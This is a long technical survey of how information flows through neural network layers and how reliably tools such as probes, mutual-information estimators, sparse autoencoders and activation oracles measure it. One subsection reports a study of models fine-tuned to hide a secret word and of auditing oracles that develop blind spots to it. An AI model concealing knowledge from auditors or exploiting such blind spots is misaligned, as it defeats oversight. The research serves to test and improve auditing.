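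1. Take two prompts and let g(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the network's weights are θ. The prompts collide if g(θ) = 0.
2. Every component of the network is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. So g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
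3. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the last vector can simply record the token and its position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first token that differs into the last position.
4. Random starting weights, such as draws from a Gaussian distribution, have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume.
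5. A step of gradient descent is also an analytic function of the weights. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten one that has volume onto a set that has none. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero throughout training.

The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts and the result holds for all of them at once. The network computes the last vector from each earlier layer, so each of those layers, taken as a whole, must also distinguish all the prompts.

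The proof applies only to networks with analytic activation functions. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed modern language models and proved that the activation functions they found in use are analytic. Someone could still engineer a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof also doesn't cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, so uniqueness is still an assumption for BERT.

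Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model. These tests still cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the case against collisions depends mostly on the proof.

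An algorithm called SipIt can recover a prompt from all the vectors at one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking 28 seconds on average for a prompt of 20 tokens.

In these models, the probed layer must contain whatever the prompt reveals about the label, so missing information can't be why a probe fails. For the same reason, a probe's success is less of a discovery than it seems.

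### Finite precision

The proof ignores the fact that computers round numbers. Pimentel and colleagues set the issue aside in a footnote. Rounding a model's weights to a coarse grid, known as quantisation, removes the guarantee, because the grid has no volume and step 4 no longer applies. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and SipIt still recovered every prompt from two 4-bit models.

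Rounding the activations sets a harder limit. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a last-token vector. But nearly all of the possible prompts are random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so the limit doesn't force prompts that people would actually write to share a vector. A whole layer can also hold more than one vector can, because it has a vector for every token.

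Total information can clearly distinguish layers when one of them has very few possible values. For example, a classifier's final "yes" or "no" holds at most 1 bit, however much information the layer before it holds.

### The dispute over the information plane

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that hidden layers first gain and then lose information. But if a network keeps every input distinct, its hidden layers can't literally lose information.

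*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) argues that if the input varies continuously and the network adds no randomness, I(X;T) is infinite for activation functions such as tanh. If there is a finite set of equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is the same constant for almost any weights. The original experiment had 4,096 inputs and tanh units, so the true value was 12 bits at every hidden layer throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged on 12 bits.

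An earlier objection concerned the activation function. Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU units. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that the estimated information about the input seemed to keep rising in all the ReLU layers and fell only in the last layer, which used sigmoid units. Like tanh, a sigmoid levels off at both ends, and Saxe and colleagues concluded that this leveling off caused the compression.

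With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the top bin starts at about 0.93. A tanh unit turns the sums 2 and 3 into 0.96 and 0.995, which both land in that bin, so the estimate treats them as identical. A ReLU unit leaves them at 2 and 3. As weights grow during training, more of a tanh unit's outputs fall into the two outermost bins.

Others replied that compression is not limited to such functions. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found it with three functions that don't level off at both ends (ELU, Swish and centred softplus), though it was strongest with tanh. Some individual ReLU networks also compressed, occasionally before any fitting phase, but the average over 50 ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the theory, cites several studies that found compression with ReLU. In one of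 them, compression appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 study found that compression can also occur with ReLU when the inputs contain both relevant and irrelevant information.

These replies are a good answer to Saxe and colleagues, whose explanation was too narrow, but they don't answer Goldfeld and colleagues. If the true value is constant, a falling estimate must be measuring something else, whatever the activation function.

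Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 of these studies. Five reported no compression and nine reported mixed results. One of the five, by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, shares an author with the original paper. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

### What bins and noise measure

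Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the binned estimates measured clustering. During training, a network moves the vectors for inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them share a bin.

To make I(X;T) meaningful, they built networks that add random Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Noise makes nearby vectors hard to distinguish, so I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that one can still tell apart.

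The simplest example is a single tanh unit that receives one of four equally likely inputs: −3, −1, 1 or 3. The first three belong to one class and the last to another. If the four outputs are far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise, the unit carries 2 bits of information about its input. If training squeezes the first three outputs together until the noise makes them indistinguishable, the unit carries only 0.81 bits. Without the noise, it would carry 2 bits in both cases.

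Training can look like lossy compression even when the network loses no information, because the differences between inputs can become too small for the measurement to detect. Conklin and colleagues describe the training of language models as lossy compression. When their estimate of information about the input falls, the current token has less influence on the vector's broad direction, but someone with the vector's exact values could still recover the token.

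Geiger gives an example of how much the estimate of I(X;T) depends on bin size. Suppose a layer maps 512 inputs into four tight clusters, one for each of four equally common classes. The estimate is 2 bits if each cluster fits into its own bin, 0 bits if one bin covers everything, and 9 bits if every point has its own bin. Making the bins larger has the same effect as shrinking all the activations.

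So the estimates lose the property that made mutual information attractive. Doubling every activation is reversible, so it doesn't change the true mutual information, but it can change the estimate. The data-processing inequality also need not hold for estimates, so they can rise with depth. Geiger concludes that the information plane is still worth drawing as a picture of the layer's geometry. The other side seems to have moved towards this view. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, calls the results on compression inconsistent and cites a 2021 finding that the fall in mutual information is essentially geometric.

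Adding noise to the layers of the XOR example makes them differ in their information about y, but not in their information about the input. In both layers, the four vectors are the corners of the same square, so equal noise leaves the layers with equal information about the input. But one can read y from a single noisy unit in layer B, while in layer A it depends on two noisy units, and an error in either gives the wrong answer. Layer A therefore loses information about y faster as the noise grows.

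Noise and binning limit how precisely someone can read the vector, whereas V-information limits what they can compute from it. Either limit can distinguish layers that have the same total information, but the result then depends on the limit as well as the layer.

### Why probe results rise and fall with depth

Probe results often peak at a middle layer, which seems to break the data-processing inequality. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain this by treating the probe's result as a lower bound on the mutual information. If a later layer arranges the classes so that a straight boundary separates them better, a linear probe's estimate rises toward the true value, even though the true value can't rise. In layers after that, the estimate may drop again because the information is stored in a form that is harder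 for a linear probe to read.

They tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers, using recordings in six languages. When the task was to identify which of 76 words a clip contained, a linear probe did best at the middle layers. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units recovered more information, and fine-tuning all the remaining layers, in effect using them as the probe, recovered the most. The peak at the middle layers was also flatter with the larger probes, so much of the apparent decline in later layers came from the linear probe's limits.

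The shape of the curve also depended on the task. The linear probe's results didn't peak in the middle when the probe had to identify speech sounds instead of words, and the peak for words faded when Choi and colleagues kept only the more common words.

However, the linear probe received each clip's vectors averaged over time. The data-processing inequality applies to the complete layer but not to such an average, so some of the early rise could be a real increase in the information in the averaged vector.

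Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a representation is. They prove that if a linear probe can separate two equally common classes with margin d, the error in its estimate is less than e^(−d), so a wider margin lowers this limit on the error. But scaling up the probe's weights also widens the margin, so the margin is informative about the layer only if training keeps the weights from growing.

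Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *TAPIOCA*, which studies why deleting layers sometimes improves a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and its accuracy on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was 36.7%. Removing selected layers without retraining raised it to 44.1%. No deletion helped on the kind of mathematics problem the model had been trained for.

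Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement from deleting layers to geometry. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors with unusual lengths and distances between them, and some layers exaggerate the distortion. The researchers also considered whether the deleted layers had been destroying information about the answer, which they estimated by training a classifier at each layer. The estimate fell sharply at several layers, and deleting the selected layers raised it at the next one, which seemed consistent with this explanation. But they rejected it because the procedure had also deleted layers that increased the estimate.

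The sharp falls are unlikely to be real losses of information, given the proof for decoder-only models. More likely, the answer became harder for the classifier to extract.

### How much of its input a layer preserves

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability* measures how well a linear decoder can rebuild small sampled patches of a layer's input from the layer's output, instead of estimating total information. The paper trains a decoder for each convolutional layer of nine image classifiers and scores it by R², the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

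Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the score fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. This looks like steady forgetting, but depth wasn't the best explanation. The score depended more consistently on how much each layer had to squeeze its input, measured as the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 with the same dimensions show the pattern:

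| Layer in the group | Squeeze | Input recovered (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9× | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5× | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8× | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6× | 0.38 |

Training had only a modest effect. In 10 of 13 networks (the nine, plus four trained on smaller images), trained layers preserved less of their input than layers with random weights, but the average difference was never much more than 0.1. Most of the loss therefore came from the network's design and its input.

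The researchers avoid calling the score mutual information. They compared the two in simple cases where they could calculate both exactly, after adding noise so that the information would differ between layers. The two measures usually agreed, but sometimes they ranked layers in opposite orders. For two layers of ResNet18, the trained filters carried less mutual information about the input than random filters did, yet at low noise a linear decoder could rebuild more of the input from the trained filters. The measures can disagree because R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise.

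### What survives into the logits

The scores that a language model's unembedding matrix gives to the tokens in its vocabulary are called logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues used their yes-or-no questions about pictures to find out how much irrelevant detail gets that far. They trained linear probes on the hidden layers, on tuned-lens readings and on the highest logits. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes, where L is the number of layers in the model (33 to 41 in the models they tested):

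| What the probe sees | Colour of the target object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for two tokens, at every layer | 62% | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 1.78 |
| Top L logits | 84% | 1.51 |
| Top 2L logits | 85% | 1.27 |
| Top 15L logits | 85% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", reveal almost nothing about the colour. A few dozen logits reveal as much about it as the best hidden layer, even when the question didn't mention colour. It takes more logits to recover details of the other objects, and even several hundred give a less accurate object count than the hidden layer does. So the model discards very little before it finally chooses a word, and it preserves details of the object it was asked about better than details of the background.

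Total information might not show this narrowing at all. Two logits stored with 16 bits each can hold up to 32 bits, far more than the 3 bits needed to name one of eight colours. The probes instead measured how much of the scene a linear reader can recover.

That quantity is also more relevant to privacy, since some companies let users see a model's top 20 logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave their probes only the top 20 logits for each answer, the probes still identified the target's colour up to 48% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and up to 56% for LLaVA-7B, another of the three models, compared with 12% for guessing.

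## How far the result depends on the measuring tool

Researchers need a tool to observe a layer's mutual information or its features, whether an estimator, a probe, a dictionary or a second model. They have argued about probes for years and can test them with control tasks. The other tools have their own errors, some of them much larger.

### How much a sample can certify

Suppose someone wants to state that a layer holds at least B nats of information about the input (a nat is about 1.44 bits), using a method that is right 99% of the time whatever the data look like. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such method can certify very much. With N samples, where N is at least 50, B will almost always be at most

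2 ln N + 5

The proof uses the birthday paradox. A layer's information about X can't exceed the entropy of X, so certifying 20 nats of information also certifies at least 20 nats of entropy. Suppose that N sampled inputs contain no repeats. We would expect this if X had unlimited possible values, but also if X had only 50N² equally likely values. The sample contains about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/(50N²), so the chance of a repeat is only about 1%. We therefore can't reliably tell the two cases apart from the sample. In the second case the entropy is only ln(50N²), or about 2 ln N + 4, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't certify more than that.

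Many estimators treat mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between true pairs of inputs and vectors and pairs shuffled at random. The ceiling for these is lower, at ln N. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, put it the other way round: certifying I nats takes about e^I samples. The two limits give these minimum sample sizes:

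| Information to certify | Divergence-based methods | Any method |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 nats (5.5 bits, the most a layer can hold about a 45-way label) | 45 | no real limit |
| 20 nats (29 bits) | 485 million | 1,800 |
| 100 nats (144 bits) | 3 × 10⁴³ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The last column shows only what the theorem does not rule out, so there may be no method that can certify 20 nats from 1,800 samples.

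Twenty nats is very little information about an input. Two tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 carry 34 bits, or more than 23 nats. A part-of-speech tag carries far less than either limit. The amount of information matters, though, and some labels carry a lot. The grammatical trees that Pimentel and colleagues probed for carry about 31 bits per sentence.

A probe's estimate is H(Y) − cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is easy to measure as the probe's average loss on new examples. H(Y) is also easy to measure for 45 labels, because one can count how often each occurs, but it is hard to measure when most values of Y never occur twice.

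The theorem covers only methods with a guarantee that holds for any distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up that guarantee and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each measured by the cross-entropy of a fitted model. This estimate can be too high or too low, like the gain over a baseline that Pimentel and colleagues measured. But in tests with known answers, it did better than the estimators that give lower bounds.

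### Contrastive estimates and batch size

InfoNCE, a popular estimator, turns measurement into a matching game. A scoring network f receives one input x, the vector t₁ that x produced, and K − 1 vectors from other inputs. The estimate is the average of

log [ f(x,t₁) / ((1/K) · Σ f(x,tₖ)) ]

The score of the true vector also appears in the sum, so the fraction is at most K and the estimate is at most log K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit by rewriting the estimate as log K minus the cross-entropy of the network's guess about which pairs belong together. Even perfect guessing shows only that the network can pick one candidate out of K.

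In one test in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), the true mutual information was 8 bits, but the contrastive estimates levelled off near 7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the batch size, 128. The estimate approaches the true value as the batch grows, as *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) explains, but each extra bit requires doubling the batch. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) says that the mutual information for natural images is likely to exceed this limit, and mentions very large batches and stored examples as remedies.

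This kind of saturation can make different layers look the same. If one layer held 40 bits about the input and another held 12, a batch of 128 would give an estimate of about 7 bits for both.

The ceiling isn't a problem when the true value is only a few bits, as in the physics problems that *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* studies. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* reports that neural estimators can be reliable even on data with 500 dimensions, if the dependence between the two variables runs through only a few underlying dimensions.

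### Counting patterns in binary networks

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoided neural estimators by studying networks whose hidden units are either 0 or 1. A layer then has a finite number of possible patterns, and its information about the input is the entropy of those patterns, which one can estimate by counting how often each pattern occurs.

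Counting also has a limit, which depends on the number of samples. Nothnagel and Geiger tested it on 1,000 samples of D independent random bits, whose true entropy they knew. The estimates began to fall short when D reached about seven or eight and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because by then almost every sample had its own pattern. For 20 fair bits, the estimate is therefore about half the true entropy.

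The same shortage of data pushes the estimate of information about the label up. If every example has its own pattern, the pattern seems to determine the label perfectly, even if the layer holds no information about it. A plot on the information plane can therefore show too little information about the input and too much about the label.

Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that reliable estimates take about 800 samples for a layer of seven binary neurons and 10,000 for a layer of ten. At the same rate of growth, a layer of 20 would need billions. They trained 375 networks on four datasets and measured only layers narrow enough to estimate reliably. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network for handwritten digits, it ended just above 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), which suggests that the layer had reduced its inputs to about ten patterns,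 one for each digit.

These networks do discard information, whereas the binned estimates for networks with continuous activations mostly reflected how clustered the activations were. But more compression did not consistently go with better accuracy on new data. The relationship depended on the task, the network's design and the amount of weight decay, so these results don't support the claim that compression explains why networks generalise. The layers were also far smaller than those of a language model.

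### Dictionaries from different random seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and ideally its features would not depend on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired off the features of one with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

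Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,072 features from Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, yet its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary will therefore probably miss some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

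The XOR example shows how this can happen. On layer B, an autoencoder with three features can rebuild every vector exactly whether it gives y its own feature or spreads it over two. Training a TopK autoencoder that may use two features at a time favors neither dictionary, so the random start may determine which one it learns.

Some design choices reduce the problem. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and autoencoders that penalise the size of activations instead of fixing the number of active features. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to measure consistency routinely and reports a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with suitable design choices. This score is an average similarity between matched features, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30%.

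Another reply is that the unstable features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

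Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Removing stable features still damaged GPT-2's predictions far more.

The unstable features didn't recur individually across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This is a good answer to the claim that the features are random, but it also means that an individual one doesn't deserve much trust. GPT-2 is also a small model, and Paulo and Belrose found the least overlap in the largest model they tested.

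### Random networks and random dictionaries

A tool for finding what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature. They then tested how well each description predicted where its feature was active.

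In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. For example, one feature of an untrained network responded to the word "papers", and its description mentioned academic papers and court documents. The scores were near chance only in a control where every token received fresh random noise as its starting vector.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself is responsible. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that sparse structure well enough for an autoencoder to recover it. A different measurement did distinguish the networks. In the trained ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones most features still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained networks, not that there is nothing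 extra to find.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary random instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and two other sets of activations. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third, "soft-frozen" version they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The best of these came close to ordinary autoencoders:

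| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because the strongest results mostly come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Those directions could still change a lot, since one that starts at right angles to a target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

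Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

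### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan traced part of the instability to a few coordinates that, in many language models, take enormous values at a few tokens. A single direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations.

This distorts the usual measure of quality, the share of variance explained. Suppose the variance is 999 along the dominant direction and 1 in all the others combined. A dictionary that reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly but misses a third of the variance in the others still explains 99.97% of the total. In general, if the dominant direction has a share w of the variance, the reported error is smaller than the error in the other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance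 but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Dependence on the measuring tool also distorts the choice of features to study. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, the features ranked highest were less reproducible than features chosen at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

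Delisle and Tan attribute this to the many ways a dictionary can rebuild one dominant direction. It can use a single feature that points along that direction, or several that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel. TopK does not favour either option, so each seed produces a different set of features. Removing one feature from the set breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes that feature look important. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation size, which favours features aligned with the dominant direction, the share of top-50 features that matched across seeds in GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95%.

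They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the matching share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving the features aligned with that direction out of the ranking gave a matching share of 77.5–96%.

So this error is largely fixable, and it isn't universal. The ranking problem didn't appear in the two Gemma 2 models, and several published collections of dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, show almost no gap between the reported error and the error outside the dominant direction. But the repair doesn't make whole dictionaries reproducible. With it, between 44% and 68% of all features matched across seeds, about the same as without it.

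### Oracles that learn not to report

An activation oracle is also a trained model, and its training can leave it with blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle to name the word. One might expect an oracle trained on a particular model to be best at reading that model, but the opposite happened:

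| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but could still pick up "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

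A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could still identify the word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the oracle's ability to output the word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the fault is in how the oracle turns its internal state into an answer. One plausible reason is that the word was present throughout training, whatever the question, so it was never useful for choosing between answers.

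An auditor could guard against this by using an oracle trained on the original model. Such an oracle did very well here, and Karvonen and colleagues used one in their own secret-word tests. But this requires a version of the model from before it acquired the secret, which the auditor may not have. The evidence also covers only one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

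### Which errors researchers can catch

The ceilings on information estimates are the easiest errors to catch, because researchers can calculate them in advance. An estimate of 6.9 bits from a batch of 128 may be limited by the batch size, and doubling the batch would show whether the estimate rises. A probe trained on a few dozen labels doesn't have this problem, so information about labels is much safer to report than information about whole inputs.

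Dictionaries have no comparable formula, so researchers need controls such as a second seed, a random network or a dictionary trained without the dominant direction. Each tests for something different. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can recur across dictionaries without its description being correct. Dictionaries can also share a mistake. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, all four kinds of autoencoder favoured the common features, so agreement between them would not have revealed the rare ones they missed. Dictionaries may also agree partly because they share a random seed, and Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same one for every dictionary in Gemma Scope.

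Omissions are the worst errors because a missing feature or an unreported word looks just like one that was never there. The oracles with blind spots were often confident in their wrong answers. Probes can also miss information, as when a linear probe finds 0 bits about y in layer A. Bersia and Gaintseva could measure their oracles' omissions only because they had chosen the secret words, and Korznikov and colleagues could count the missing features only because they had created them. Planting known answers is therefore the best available test for omissions, but it gives a miss rate only for the kinds of things researchers plant.

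## Is the information a layer holds the information the network uses?

A measurement can avoid all of these errors and still describe information that the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's accuracy is not evidence for or against the network using the information. They say that finding out requires removing the information and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task.

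A small change to the XOR example shows why. Layer C is layer B plus a copy of its second unit, so it stores (a, y, y). The network outputs the value of the second unit, and no later layer uses the third.

| | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information about y (linear reader) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Probe accuracy on y | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs that change when the unit is set to zero | half | none |

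No measure of information can separate the two units, because they always hold the same value. Partial information decomposition classes the bit as redundant, which shows that there are two copies but not which one the network uses. Reading activations directly has the same problem. The label "the flips differ" fits both units, and a sparse autoencoder would probably merge them into one feature that gives both equal weight. Removing that feature would change the output, even though the network uses only one of the units.

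In a network this small, one could also check the later weights and see that those for the third unit are zero. In a large model, a feature can affect the output through many later steps, so the weights are harder to follow, but they can still be used to make testable predictions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens it should promote. For about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B, these included a clear group of related tokens. They removed 100 such features per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active, and did the same in Llama-3.1-8B. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the top predicted token more than removing an equally large feature without a clear token group. The median change was 0.8–7.1 logits, against 0.02–0.13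 for the comparison features. So weights can predict some effects well, at least for features that act directly on the output and on the prompts where those features are most active.

### Properties the task doesn't need

Networks store information that does not help with the task they were trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to predict the tense of other sentences from the networks' representations.

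For one type of recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because none of the verbs in its test sentences appeared in its training sentences.

Most of the information seems to have come from the word vectors, which other researchers trained earlier on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and in artificial data the networks even encoded a property that was random noise for the task. A layer can keep a property simply because nothing in training removes it, and this doesn't depend on the design of these networks, which are much older and simpler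 than current language models.

### Amnesic probing

Ravichander and colleagues controlled what a network could learn to use. Elazar and colleagues instead took a finished model, BERT, and deleted properties from the vectors that it uses to predict words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier used, by projecting the vectors onto the space where its weights have no effect.
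3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Deleting directions could do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly:

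| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
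| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is convincing. Deleting them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't need at this layer. The probe found them easily, yet deleting them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them.

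The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the deleted label back and retrained its final step. This restored word accuracy for most properties, but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

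The answer also depends on the task. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, but these tests left the words visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion. So phrase boundaries do seem to help a little with the task BERT was trained for.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from deletion (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses a property.

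Elazar and colleagues also assume the reverse, that a model can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. This assumption fails when the rest of the model is more powerful than the probe, which can happen with a linear probe on layer A.

### Complete and selective interventions

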